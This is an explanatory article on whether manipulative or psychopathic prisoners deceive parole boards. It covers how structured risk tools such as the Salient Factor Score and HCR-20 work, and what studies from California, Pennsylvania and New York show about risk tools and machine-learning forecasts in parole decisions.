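If psychopathic people win release through charm, the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, known as Factor 1, should help them. In *Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, Krstic, Harris and Knight (2024) tested this with 207 men at the Massachusetts Treatment Center, a secure institution for sexual offenders whom the state considers dangerous. Factor 1 was unrelated to which men the authorities chose for gradual release.

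Men with higher scores on Factor 2, the lifestyle and antisocial traits, were more likely to be chosen for release. Krstic and colleagues had expected the opposite, and there is no obvious reason why impulsive, irresponsible men would make better candidates. The two factors also interacted, so that among men with high Factor 2 scores, those who were also more callous and manipulative were less likely to be released. Decision-makers may have noticed manipulation only in men whose records gave them a reason to look for it.

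This study is better evidence about charm than the Canadian one because it separates the two factors, but it does not refute the Canadian result. The institution specialised in sexual offenders, and staff who have treated a man for years may be harder to fool than a parole board that meets him once. With only 207 men, the study could have missed a modest effect. In California, PCL-R scores also had little influence on parole decisions once researchers accounted for two other risk tools.

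The Massachusetts study also found that a short actuarial scale of past offences and similar facts predicted new sexual offences, but psychopathy did not predict reoffending. Krstic and colleagues suggest that this was because many of the men had offended against children. Among the men studied, those who were psychopathic were apparently no riskier to release than others with the same record.

One study offers some support for the idea that psychopathic people can manipulate the legal system. Helinä Häkkänen-Nyholm and Robert Hare examined the cases of 546 people convicted of homicide in Finland between 1995 and 2004. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to have left the scene and denied responsibility. They also tended to get reduced sentences and to succeed when they appealed to a higher court.

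Häkkänen-Nyholm and Hare presumed that impression management lay behind these outcomes, but other explanations fit as well. Someone who leaves the scene and admits nothing gives the police less evidence, so the prosecution may only be able to prove a lesser crime. That could be cunning, but it doesn't require charming anyone in court. A court also decides what happened under rules of evidence, while a release board judges the future with far more discretion.

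### Good behaviour in treatment

Boards often give credit for doing well in a treatment programme, so a manipulative prisoner has good reason to do well. Porter told Spears that no treatment works for psychopathic men, and that treatment may even teach them how to look remorseful. Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, seemed to confirm this fear. They rated 283 sexual offenders on their behaviour in group sessions, the quality of their homework, and the motivation and change they showed. Men who scored high on psychopathy and had behaved well in treatment were almost four times as likely as the rest to commit a serious new offence after release. Seto and Barbaree had expected the men who did well in treatment to reoffend less.

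A later follow-up of the same men, *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), used more complete records from a national police database and did not reproduce the finding. Psychopathy still predicted both general and serious recidivism, but behaviour in treatment no longer did, and the combination of the two had no special effect. The longer follow-up did not explain the change. Much of the original gap seems to have come from offences missing from the first set of records.

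Incomplete records could make one group look more dangerous than another even if both reoffend at the same rate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 men in each group reoffend. If the records show 16 of those cases in one group and only 4 in the other, the first group will appear to reoffend four times as often.

Two other studies do not support the original finding. *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2006) found that among men with PCL-R scores of 25 or more, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner, as one would expect. The result was no longer significant after the researchers removed men who had dropped out, so dropping out may explain most of it. *Recidivism and treatment behaviour among high-risk/high-need sexual offenders with psychopathic traits* followed 117 men for almost seven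 years on average. It found that psychopathic men who had behaved well in treatment did not reoffend significantly more than men with low scores, but with so few men, it could have missed a real difference.

A board therefore has no sound reason to hold good behaviour in treatment against a psychopathic applicant, as it might have done after reading the 1999 study, but it doesn't have much reason to be impressed by it either. Hare and Neumann are less pessimistic about treatment than Porter. They doubt that programmes can teach empathy or conscience, but see early signs that programmes aimed at self-control and avoiding relapse may make later offences less serious. If they are right, whether an applicant has learned to handle the situations that led to his crimes matters much more than whether he feels differently about them.

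### Do psychopathic people lie better, or only more often?

Psychopathic people lie more than others almost by definition, since pathological lying is an item on the psychopathy checklist. Lying more often could by itself give them a reputation for lying well. Suppose one group of applicants tells a board 10 lies, another group tells 50, and the board misses about half of all lies, as people usually do in experiments. The board would miss five of the first group's lies and 25 of the second's. Looking back, members might decide that the second group lied more skilfully, even though both groups' lies were equally convincing.

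There is some evidence that people with more psychopathic traits are good at imitating emotions. Angela Book and her team tested this in experiments, and Brock University reports that the results fitted the theory. Imitating an emotion for a few moments is much easier than keeping up a false account for years.

Other evidence suggests that high scorers do not get better at manipulation with practice. In the 2001 study, Porter, Birt and Boer compared the number of charges against each man with the number of his convictions. A man who was learning to manipulate the legal system should have been convicted on a smaller share of his charges as he got older, but high scorers showed no such decline. The measure is crude, because a conviction depends on witnesses and physical evidence as well as on what the accused says, but decades of practice at lying should still have lowered the share somewhat.

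In a later analysis of the lie-detection experiments, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that some people look more honest than others whether or not they are telling the truth. If this is true of some psychopathic people, it would help them even when they had nothing to hide, and a truthful but awkward applicant would be at a disadvantage. Whether psychopathic people lie better or only more often, a board's best protection is still to check applicants' statements against records and give little weight to their manner.

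Research on impression management gives boards little reason to treat an attempt to look good as a warning sign. Psychologists measure impression management with questionnaires about common failings, such as swearing or talking about friends behind their backs. Someone who denies all of them gets a high score, because hardly anyone is that virtuous. In studies including *Predictive validity despite social desirability* (2003) and *Impression management and self-report among violent offenders* (2006), Jeremy Mills, Daryl Kroner and colleagues gave Canadian prisoners a questionnaire of this kind and followed them after release. Prisoners with higher scores reoffended less. Adjusting the prisoners' other answers for impression management did not make those answers better predictors of reoffending.

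One explanation is that some of these people did behave better than most prisoners and were exaggerating rather than inventing. Another is that people who care what others think have one more reason to stay out of trouble. But the prisoners were filling in forms for research, and their answers did not determine whether they were released. Claiming never to swear is also very different from inventing a story about why one attacked women. The studies support tolerating ordinary self-flattery, but they have little bearing on an elaborate false account like the one the High Court suspected in the Worboys case.

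### Jack Unterweger and Usman Khan

In 1976 an Austrian court sentenced Jack Unterweger to life in prison for strangling an 18-year-old woman. He began writing in prison, and his memoir, *Fegefeuer* ("Purgatory"), made him famous. Writers, journalists and politicians campaigned for his release, and many of them saw him as proof that prison could reform a murderer. He left on parole in May 1990 after serving the minimum of 15 years. He then worked as a journalist and reported on a series of murders of prostitutes, some of which he had committed. In 1994 a jury in Graz convicted him of nine murders committed after his release. He killed himself that night, before he could appeal.

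Unterweger's supporters judged him largely by his books, and he controlled everything in them. Writing well about a violent childhood takes talent and some understanding of one's past, but a man can have both and still be dangerous. Official records showed that he had earlier convictions for violence against women, that a psychiatrist at his murder trial had regarded him as a sadistic psychopath, and that a detective in Salzburg suspected him of a second killing. The detective's suspicion was unproven, but the convictions and the psychiatrist's opinion were reason enough to give the memoir little weight.

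No release board decided to free Usman Khan, though his case is often told as one of a terrorist who fooled the authorities into letting him go. He had pleaded guilty to preparing for acts of terrorism, and in 2012 an English judge gave him an indeterminate sentence, under which he would have needed the Parole Board's approval to be released. The Court of Appeal replaced it with a fixed term the next year, and he was released automatically by law, under supervision, in December 2018.

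Khan persuaded people mainly before and after that date. He had taken programmes meant to turn people away from extremism, and had joined Learning Together, a Cambridge University scheme in which prisoners and students studied side by side. Its staff held him up as a success. In November 2019 he killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones, who had both been involved in the scheme, at one of its events at Fishmongers' Hall in London. Before his release, prison staff had received intelligence that he meant to return to his old ways and might carry out an attack. A prison psychologist had also warned about his risk. In 2021 an inquest jury criticised how the agencies had managed him and shared information, and found that his image as a "poster boy" was part of the reason people missed the danger.

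In both cases, the people who were most impressed had seen the man's best work, while others held contrary evidence. That is a good reason to make sure whoever decides sees both. The two cases don't show how often persuasive people deceive release boards, because such cases become notorious only when something terrible happens afterwards.

Suppose two boards each release 10,000 people. Insincere applicants fool the first board 2,000 times, and one in 1,000 of them later commits a notorious crime. Insincere applicants fool the second board only 200 times, but they are more dangerous, and one in 100 commits such a crime. Each board will have two notorious failures, although the first was fooled ten times as often.

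Newspapers seldom report on the prisoner who exaggerated his remorse and then lived quietly, or on the one whose remorse was sincere but who killed someone five years later while drunk. Journalists almost never hear about the applicant whom a board recognised as manipulative and refused. After a released prisoner commits a crime, the pleasant manner that had looked like maturity starts to look sinister, so even a careful history of the case will tend to find more warning signs than board members could have recognised at the time.

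To estimate how often boards are wrong about applicants' honesty, researchers would have to check what a random sample of applicants told the board against evidence from other sources. The sample would have to include people who never reoffended and people the board refused, some of whom may have told the truth without being believed.

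## How do structured risk tools work, and which parts can a speaker influence?

Structured risk tools help a board base part of its decision on facts that don't depend on anyone's honesty, even when it can't tell which applicants are honest. Each tool lists the factors an assessor must consider, and some also fix how much each factor counts. An applicant can do almost nothing about an item that counts past convictions, but a persuasive one may improve a rating of attitude or insight within an hour. Tools that use only criminal records are hard to manipulate, but they can't reflect that someone has changed.

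### From Burgess to the federal guidelines

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published an early set of parole prediction tables in 1928. He compared about 3,000 men paroled in Illinois on 21 factors. A man got one point for each factor on which men in his category had broken parole less often than average, and a higher total meant a better chance of success. Some factors were facts, such as age, but others depended on an official's opinion, such as a man's "social type", which might be "ne'er-do-well" or "farm boy".

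Burgess's method has lasted because simple addition works about as well as anything more complicated. Later researchers tried statistical methods that gave each factor its own weight. Hoffman and Beck (1974) report in *Parole Decision-Making* that these methods fitted the original cases better but lost more of their accuracy on new ones, because the weights partly reflect chance features of the original sample. Simple addition also gives busy staff fewer chances to make mistakes.

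Parole boards made little use of such tables until the early 1970s, when the U.S. Board of Parole, which dealt with federal prisoners, began working with researchers from the National Council on Crime and Delinquency. In a preface to one of the project's reports, the board's chairman, Maurice Sigler, admitted that members didn't know whether they were using the right factors, or even which factors they were using. Members told the public that they considered education, military service, drinking and much else, but nobody could say whether a good military record outweighed a drinking problem. The researchers found that the factors that mattered most in practice were the severity of the offence, the risk of failure on parole, and conduct in prison.

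The board turned this into a written policy, a table showing the usual time in prison for each combination of severity and risk. Examiners could depart from the table if they gave specific reasons. Sigler expected the policy to make decisions more consistent, and easier to criticise because outsiders could see how much weight each factor received. Carroll and colleagues explain that such guidelines were a common response to complaints that parole decisions were arbitrary, inconsistent and inaccurate. From late 1973 the federal board estimated risk with the Salient Factor Score, a short scale that Hoffman and Beck had helped to develop.

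These changes limited the influence of persuasive applicants mostly as a by-product, but one part of the system was explicitly meant to do so. *Federal Parole Decision-Making* (1982) describes the procedures of the U.S. Parole Commission, as the board was by then called. Most prisoners had a first hearing within 120 days of arriving in prison, where they received a provisional release date based mainly on their offence and record. Exceptional work in prison programmes could bring the date forward, but only slightly. Two researchers, Barbara Stone-Meierhoefer and Peter Hoffman, explained that a large reward would have made release dates uncertain again and tempted prisoners to join programmes "merely to impress the Parole Commission".

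The Commission also paid less attention to progress in prison because many experts had come to believe that behaviour there could not reliably predict behaviour outside. It had once tried to release people when they had made the most progress, but had given this up by 1980, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Sentencing Options Federal District Judges* (1980). The Pennsylvania study supports the experts on new convictions. But Georgia's experience suggests that ignoring progress can make prisoners behave worse, even if progress predicts nothing. The federal system kept some of the incentive to behave well by delaying release for serious misconduct.

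### Three designs

An actuarial tool adds up fixed items by a set rule and gives the reoffending rate of past people with the same score. To build the Salient Factor Score, Hoffman and Beck took 902 people, a quarter of those who left federal prisons in the first half of 1970, and tested 66 facts about them against what happened over the next two years. A person counted as failing if they received a new sentence of at least 60 days, returned to prison for breaking release conditions, or absconded. The researchers left out facts that were too rare to be useful, overlapped with others or seemed unfair, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction. They then tested the remaining nine items on another 1,581 people. Their samples included prisoners who had left without parole when their sentences ran out, which reduces the problem of selective outcomes.

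The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, is a Canadian actuarial tool with 12 items of unequal weight. The item with the most weight is the score on the PCL-R, the checklist of psychopathic traits. Some of the others look odd, such as those that lower a man's score if he has been diagnosed with schizophrenia or injured his victim more severely. The developers chose items that were associated with later violence in the group they studied, whether or not anyone could explain the association.

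The Static-99R, which is used for men convicted of sexual offences, has ten items, mostly about past offences, the kinds of victim and the man's age at release. It has no item for denial or remorse, which fits the finding that, on average, denial does not predict sexual reoffending.

Other tools add factors that can change, called dynamic factors. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) gives attitudes and substance use as examples, and lists the Level of Service Inventory-Revised as one tool that includes them. A later version of that tool, the LS/CMI, has 43 items. Eight cover criminal history, and the rest cover areas such as work, friends, drug use and attitudes. The assessor still adds up points, but gets much of the information by interviewing the person.

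In structured professional judgement, an expert rates a fixed list of risk factors but does not have to add them up. The best-known example is the HCR-20, which has ten items about the person's past, five about his current state of mind and behaviour, and five about how he will manage in future. In the current version, the assessor decides whether each factor is present and how much it matters for this person. The assessor then explains why he has been violent, imagines how he might be violent again, plans how to prevent it, and finally rates the risk as low, moderate or high.

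The HCR-20 has no formula, so an assessor can rate a man as high risk because of a single decisive fact, such as a threat to kill his former partner. The Static-99R has nowhere to record the threat, so the board would have to deal with it separately. Because the HCR-20 leaves the rating to the assessor's judgment, the assessor can also give too much weight to a charming interview.

The third design structures the board's own decision. Ralph Serin, a Canadian psychologist, and his colleagues developed a framework in which board members begin with a statistical estimate of risk. They work through a fixed set of topics: criminal and parole history, self-control, response to programmes, behaviour in prison and in the community, evidence of change, the release plan, and anything unusual about the case. For each topic, members decide whether the information makes them more concerned, less concerned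 or neither. Before deciding on release, they must also deal with contradictions, such as a glowing programme report followed by a fight.

Starting with the estimate may make members less likely to neglect it after a pleasant conversation, the way the student interviewers neglected earlier grades. The framework doesn't prevent such neglect, since members still discuss change and plans. But a member who moves far from the estimate has to name the topic that justified the move, and others can then ask whether the evidence for it went beyond the applicant's word.

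### Scoring one applicant

Ray is an invented applicant who robbed a shop at 24, without firing a shot or seriously hurting anyone. He had two earlier convictions, for car theft and selling drugs. He had spent six months in jail for the drug conviction and had been out for two years when he committed the robbery. He was not on probation or parole at the time.

*A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) includes a worksheet for the 1998 version of the Salient Factor Score. A higher total means a lower risk. Ray would score as follows.

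| Item | Ray's record | Points | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earlier convictions | Two | 1 | 3 |
| B. Earlier commitments of more than 30 days | One | 1 | 2 |
| C. Age at the offence, combined with earlier commitments | 24, with one commitment | 2 | 3 |
| D. At least three years since the last such commitment | No, two years | 0 | 1 |
| E. Not under supervision or in custody at the time | Correct | 1 | 1 |
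| F. Aged 41 or more at the offence | No | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 10 |

The total can't reach 11, because item F adds a point only if the other five items come to 9 or less. This rule comes from the scoring manual, which the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2002) revised. The manual leaves little room for opinion. For example, if Ray had committed both earlier offences before his arrest for either, they would count as one conviction. The assessor doesn't have to interview him, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Salient Factor Score 98 (SFS98)*.

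Ray's 5 puts him in the "fair" band, between "poor" and "good". The Code of Federal Regulations still provides for the score for prisoners sentenced under District of Columbia law. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) give Ray two points towards a longer stay for being a fair risk and two more for using violence in his current offence. Four points mean 12 to 18 months in prison after he first becomes eligible for parole. If he were eligible after 60 months, the guideline would be 72 to 78 months.

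Ray's conduct in prison can change that range. Serious misconduct adds months, and outstanding work in programmes subtracts a third of the time he sustains it. If he did outstanding work for 30 months, his range would fall by ten months, to between 62 and 68 months.

Another year between leaving jail and robbing the shop would have helped him more, but nothing he says at a hearing can change that interval. It would have raised his score from 5 to 6, which counts as a good risk, and the guideline would have added no time beyond his eligibility date.

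### What does the score mean for one person?

The worksheet gives no failure rates, but Hoffman and Beck's results for the original score show roughly what a band means. The original had nine items instead of six, so its rates are only a guide to Ray's case. The table covers the 1,581 people the researchers tested it on, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Band | Failed within two years | Succeeded | Failure rate |
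|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 189 | 235 | 45% |
| Fair | 149 | 322 | 32% |
| Good | 96 | 363 | 21% |
| Very good | 20 | 207 | 9% |
| Total | 454 | 1,127 | 29% |

The bands separate people well, with those in the poor band failing about five times as often as those in the very good band. But more than half of the people in the poor band succeeded. A board that held everyone in that band for those two years would have prevented 189 failures and needlessly detained 235 people. It would still have released 265 people who went on to fail.

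These results give an AUC of about 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. The full score had a modest correlation of 0.28 with the outcome, but in Pennsylvania the largest correlation for any judgement by officials was 0.06. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different prisoners and counted different kinds of failure.

Hoffman and Beck compared the score to a weather forecast. A 60% chance of rain means that it rained on 60% of similar days, which helps you decide whether to carry an umbrella but doesn't settle whether it will rain today. About 32 of every 100 people in the fair band failed. The board knows that Ray resembles the people in that band in a few respects, but not whether he is one of the 32. A different tool would compare him with a different group and might give him a different rate, and neither rate would be his "true" risk.

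The 1998 version has a higher AUC, 0.73. Maxfield and colleagues tested how well it predicted a new conviction, an arrest with no recorded outcome, or a revocation of supervision within two years among 6,062 American citizens sentenced in federal courts in the 1992 fiscal year. Their sample seems to have included people who received probation, and such a mixed group is usually easier to rank than a group who have all served long sentences.

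Maxfield and colleagues also tested each item separately. Item B, on earlier commitments, did not help to predict reoffending once the other items were known, but age helped a good deal. The criminal history score that federal judges used did not include age and had an AUC of 0.70. Adding an age item closed the gap.

Other tools have similar accuracy. *The role of psychopathic personality disorder in violence risk assessments* (Guy, Douglas and Hendry, 2010) found that the HCR-20 had an AUC of about 0.69 for violence across 34 samples. A 2022 meta-analysis by Helmus and colleagues found about the same AUC for the Static-99R in predicting sexual reoffending. These figures cover different groups and outcomes, so small differences between them don't show which tool is best.

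In a 2012 review, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples totalling nearly 25,000 people. Of those the violence tools had rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The tools were therefore much better at identifying people who were safe to release than people who were dangerous, partly because most people in the samples did not commit violence.

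### Which items can an applicant talk his way around?

The original Salient Factor Score was easier to influence than the version used for Ray. One of its nine items gave a point for finishing high school, and another for planning to live with a spouse or children after release. In the first sample, 82.5% of people with such a plan succeeded, compared with 62.9% of the others. Many of those with a plan presumably had families who wanted them back. But once prisoners learn that a plan is worth a point, some will say they have one whether or not their families agree.

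Later versions dropped most of the items that did not concern criminal history, and the 1998 revision removed the remaining item on drug use. The revisions also made the score more reliable. All six remaining items depend on the applicant's criminal record and age. The record alone is a useful predictor. Peter Hoffman and Sheldon Adelberg reported on 4,646 released federal prisoners in a journal published by the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (1980). About 87% of those with no earlier convictions stayed out of serious trouble for two years, compared with 64% of those with four or more.

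The table sorts items by what an applicant would have to do to improve his rating.

| Kind of item | Examples | How an applicant can improve the rating | Can it register real change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official record | Past convictions, age at the offence | By proving that the record is wrong | No |
| Observed conduct | Breaking prison rules, work in programmes | By behaving well for months or years | Yes, but mostly change seen in prison |
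| Personal history | Schooling, jobs, relationships | By making a false claim that nobody checks | Sometimes |
| Attitudes, insight and plans | Insight in the HCR-20, attitudes in the LS/CMI | By what he says in the interview | Yes, if he is sincere |

An applicant's words can matter even for the items scored from the official record. In the mid-1970s, federal prisoners received a form on which they could give their own version of the facts behind their scores. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) allowed the Commission to use any substantial information it had to calculate a score. If Ray could show that the police arrested him only once for his two earlier offences, the offences would count as one conviction and he would score 6, which would be worth at least a year to him. He would need to find the arrest record, because a sincere manner would not be enough.

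Good conduct in prison can be insincere too, but faking it takes a lot of effort. Ray would have to work unusually hard for two and a half years to save ten months.

Ratings of attitude and insight are the easiest to influence, because the assessor has to judge what the applicant means. The best protection is to require evidence from other sources. An assessor can compare the applicant's account with the police evidence when rating insight, and telephone the landlord when rating a release plan. Without such checks, the score may reflect only the assessor's impression.

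What a speaker says can also affect an actuarial tool's score indirectly. The VRAG, which looks like a list of facts, includes a PCL-R item that usually depends partly on an interview. Guy and colleagues found that leaving out the HCR-20's own psychopathy item did not reduce the tool's accuracy, and that the PCL-R added nothing to the remaining items. Dropping the item would make the HCR-20 only slightly harder to influence, because assessors would still have to judge insight and plans.

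A persuasive applicant can also aim for an override, a decision that departs from what the tool or guideline indicates. When the federal board adopted the Salient Factor Score, examiners could replace it with their own judgement if they explained why in writing. The 2014 rules list acceptable reasons for releasing someone early, such as outstanding work in programmes or new support in the community. Having to write down a reason makes it harder to release someone just for being likeable, but an examiner who has been charmed may sincerely believe the reason was something else.

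### The price of ignoring what people say

If Ray served 30 years, he would still score 5 at the age of 54, because every item on his worksheet describes him on or before the day of the robbery. Even if he had finished a degree, stopped using drugs and become too ill to climb stairs, his score would be the same. This reliance on past facts also makes the score hard to fake.

In the early 1970s, before the federal board adopted the score, researchers offered its members a seven-item scale from California. The members objected that it was "static" and ignored both progress in prison and plans for parole, according to a report by the National Council on Crime and Delinquency. The researchers built a 20-item table for them instead. The members had a point, because a board that uses only past facts will treat two men with the same record alike for as long as they are in prison, even if only one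 has changed.

A risk tool can take account of ageing, which an applicant can't fake. The Static-99R gives a man who leaves prison at 60 or older four fewer points than one who leaves before 35. The Salient Factor Score uses age at the offence instead, so it doesn't reflect later ageing. Serious illness is also fairly easy to verify. But boards usually most want to know whether an applicant's thinking has changed, which is harder to verify.

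Asking whether a man has changed is useful to the extent that assessors can recognise change. Suppose that 100 men have the same score and 30 of them would fail if released. Half of the men have changed, and five of those 50 would fail. Of the 50 who have not changed, 25 would fail. An assessor who could tell the two groups apart perfectly would give the first a 10% risk and the second a 50% risk, which is far better than giving all 100 men a 30% risk.

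Now suppose that all 100 men say they have changed, and the assessor is only as good at judging their honesty as people in lie-detection experiments, who believe about 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. The assessor would believe 57 men, about 29% of whom would fail, and doubt 43, about 32% of whom would fail. The interviews would do almost nothing to identify who will fail. They could even do harm if a board treated the assessor's confidence as strong evidence and released people mainly because of it.

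An assessor who has months of records and knows how to check a story should do better than that. Assessors can also be too suspicious, since ordinary self-flattery is not a sign of higher risk. A reasonable compromise is to start with an estimate based on the record, then adjust it for the applicant's attitudes and plans, with larger adjustments when someone else can confirm them.

### Would another assessor give the same score?

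An assessor's judgement can also distort a score. Two people who follow the Salient Factor Score manual should nearly always agree about Ray, and any disagreement would probably come from a gap in his record. But if they rated his insight, they could easily disagree without either making a mistake.

Prosecution experts tend to give higher PCL-R scores than defence experts. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Daniel Murrie and colleagues, found that the side an expert works for biases the scoring, so the gap cannot be explained only by prosecutors choosing experts known to be harsh. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, after randomly assigning each to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence.

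Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations; an effect of 0.2 is considered small. The gap was generally wider on the PCL-R, which requires more judgement, than on the Static-99R. The experts worked from files, so the offenders' charm can't have caused it. Fixed items therefore limit the effect of the assessor's loyalties as well as the applicant's persuasion, but don't eliminate it.

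Parole hearings are usually less adversarial than trials, and many boards receive a report from only one psychologist. That psychologist may still be biased, since a prison employee may fear blame for a mistaken release and a therapist may want to believe that the treatment worked. The experiment did not test either of these influences, but a board can ask a second assessor to score the file independently, particularly when the first rating depends on attitudes or insight.

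Parole board members who agree more about risk do not always agree more about release. In the federal board's trial of its 20-item table in 1971 and 1972, members who saw the table gave more similar risk estimates but split their votes just as often. Two members can agree that a man has a 32% chance of failing and still disagree about whether that is low enough to release him.

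## Have risk tools changed parole decisions and their results?

Risk tools affect who goes free only if boards act on them. California's board tended to agree with the psychologists who used the tools. In Pennsylvania, re-arrests seem to have fallen after the board began to see computer forecasts. New York's board had a risk tool, but its decisions had little to do with risk. Since August 2024, Louisiana's board has been allowed to parole only prisoners with low risk scores, and prisoners with higher scores have lost their hearings.

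### Agreeing with the psychologist

*Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions About Parole Suitability* (Guy, Kusaj and colleagues, 2014) covers 5,181 California prisoners serving life sentences who came up for parole in 2009 and 2010. Psychologists had scored them on all three tools and then rated their overall risk of violence. The board was far more likely to grant parole to prisoners rated low risk than to those rated moderate or high.

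The board was still much stricter than the psychologists. The psychologists rated 78% of these prisoners as low or moderate risk, but the board granted parole to only 11%. Even if everyone granted parole came from those two groups, the board refused about six out of seven people in them.

The board's decisions were most closely associated with the HCR-20's items on an applicant's current state of mind and how he would manage in future. On the LS/CMI, ratings of attitudes that favour crime and of how the person spent his free time best predicted refusal. An applicant can change all of these, so the board was apparently doing more than punishing people for their records. But these are also the ratings that a persuasive applicant can most easily improve by what he tells the assessor, and he can then tell the board the same things.

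The study can't show that the reports influenced the board. Commissioners read much of the same file as the psychologists and asked applicants about the same subjects, so they might have reached the same decisions without the reports. To find out, researchers need to compare similar cases that a board decided with and without the risk assessment.

### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's board

In 2008, after two parolees had shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the state's parole system. The state later had researchers build a program that forecast whether each applicant would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent one, or not arrested. The program used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many simple decision trees. It rated each forecast's reliability as low, medium or high, according to how consistently the trees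 agreed.

Staff introduced the forecasts between July and December 2012 and couldn't prepare all of them in time, so board members decided some cases without them. Berk, who had worked on the forecasts himself, used this delay to test the forecasts' effect in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016). Whether members had a forecast depended mainly on the hearing date, which made the comparison close to a random experiment. The main exception was that staff gave priority to people in prison for violence, so Berk analysed them separately.

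Among 14,283 people facing the board for the first time on their sentence, members paroled 62% of those they considered without a forecast and 58% of those they considered with one. Members had been favouring people with better forecasts even before they could see the forecasts. The table shows decisions about applicants who were not in prison for violence and whose forecasts had high reliability.

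| Forecast | Paroled when members had not seen it | Paroled when they had |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Arrest for a nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% |

Only the last row changed much. That change did not appear among people in prison for violence, where members paroled about 40% of those with a violent forecast either way. Berk attributes this to the board already having older risk scores, prison records and guidelines, which contained much of the same information.

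Berk nevertheless concluded that the forecasts had probably changed which people the board released. He trained a second program to imitate decisions that members had made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 people whose cases they had decided without them. The program predicted refusal for 17% of the people the board had paroled and parole for 48% of those it had refused. Berk warned against taking these figures literally, and they are weak evidence of any change. If the board had paroled about 62% of this group, the program's predictions differed from its decisions in about 29% of cases. But the program was wrong about 30% of the time, so its ordinary errors could explain nearly all the differences.

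The results for re-arrest are more encouraging. Berk followed 10,381 people for two years after their release on parole, some from before the forecasts were introduced and some from after. After adjustment for the trend over time, the odds of arrest during supervision fell by 34% for violence and 19% for other crimes. Calculated from his figures, the share of parolees arrested under supervision fell from about 35% to 30%.

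The improvement is surprisingly large for such a small change in decisions. Of every 100 applicants, the board had been releasing 62, of whom about 21 were later arrested. Afterwards it released 58, of whom about 17 were arrested. Refusing four more people would explain the whole drop only if all four would have been arrested if released. The board could also have swapped riskier people for safer ones, but there is little evidence for that.

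Berk acknowledged that the result might look too good to be true. He suggested that discussing the forecasts had taught board members to make better use of the ordinary file, and that decisions changed more once the forecasts were routine. Other reforms might also have helped. In the journal version of his study (2017), Berk mentions a reviewer's suggestion that the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a wider programme of criminal justice reform, played a part. When he allowed for more complicated trends over time, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically clear. The forecasts may well have reduced re-arrests, and there is no sign that they increased them.

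### New York's low-risk refusals

New York changed its law in 2011 so that its parole board would focus more on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending and less on the original crime. The board adopted a risk tool called COMPAS, which combines fixed and changeable factors. From 2012 to 2015, the board released just under 20% of applicants.

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) measured how closely the board's decisions followed risk. They trained a machine-learning program on the arrest records of 4,168 men the board had released, using 91 facts such as age, sentence and past arrests. The program then estimated every applicant's risk of arrest within three years, including those the board had refused. Among the men released, it had an AUC of 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for a violent felony arrest.

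The board refused four-fifths of applicants, but their predicted risks were very similar to those of the people it released. Of the people it released, 31% were arrested again within three years. Laqueur and Copus predicted that the figure would have been 35% if the board had released every applicant.

Selective outcomes are an obvious problem for this comparison, because the program had learned only from people the board had chosen to release. Members might have refused a man because he made a threat at the hearing, and none of the 91 facts would reveal it. Laqueur and Copus looked for signs of such hidden information in three places:

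- **Repeat hearings.** If members had known something damning about the people they refused, they should have released unusually few of them at the next hearing. A program that predicted the board's own decisions gave these people a 20% chance of release, and the board released 24% of them next time.
- **People who served their full sentences.** The board had refused 6,784 people who later went free because their sentences ran out. Their overall arrest rate matched the prediction, but 11.7% were arrested for a violent felony, compared with a predicted 9%.
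- **A sudden rise in releases.** In 2017 the board released 31% of applicants, although their characteristics had hardly changed. The program predicted that 15% of those released would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the extra releases caused the whole difference, those people were about 50% riskier than predicted.

To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus also calculated what would happen if everyone the board refused was twice as risky as the program estimated. The table uses that assumption and gives their 2015 percentages as numbers of people.

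| For every 100 applicants | Released | Arrested within three years | Arrested for a violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's actual decisions | 20 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Releasing the 20 with the lowest risk | 20 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Releasing as many as possible without raising the arrest rates | 49 | up to 16.2 | up to 2.9 |

Laqueur and Copus emphasise that the board could have more than doubled its releases without increasing the arrest rate among people released. The number of arrests would still have risen. In the table, 29 more people go free and up to ten more are arrested within three years. Some of those arrests would have happened later anyway, since most prisoners are eventually released. The case against the board is simpler in the second row, which shows that the board could have released just as many people with about half as many arrests.

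The checks cover some applicants less well than others. People serving life can't reach the end of their sentences, so the group who served their full terms leaves out many of the applicants with the most serious crimes. Yet the board seems to have been too cautious about those applicants. Only about 1% of the people it released after a second-degree murder conviction were arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Laqueur and Copus suspect that members wanted further punishment for murder or feared public anger if a murderer killed again. The law let the board consider more than risk, so some of these refusals may have been lawful judgements about punishment.

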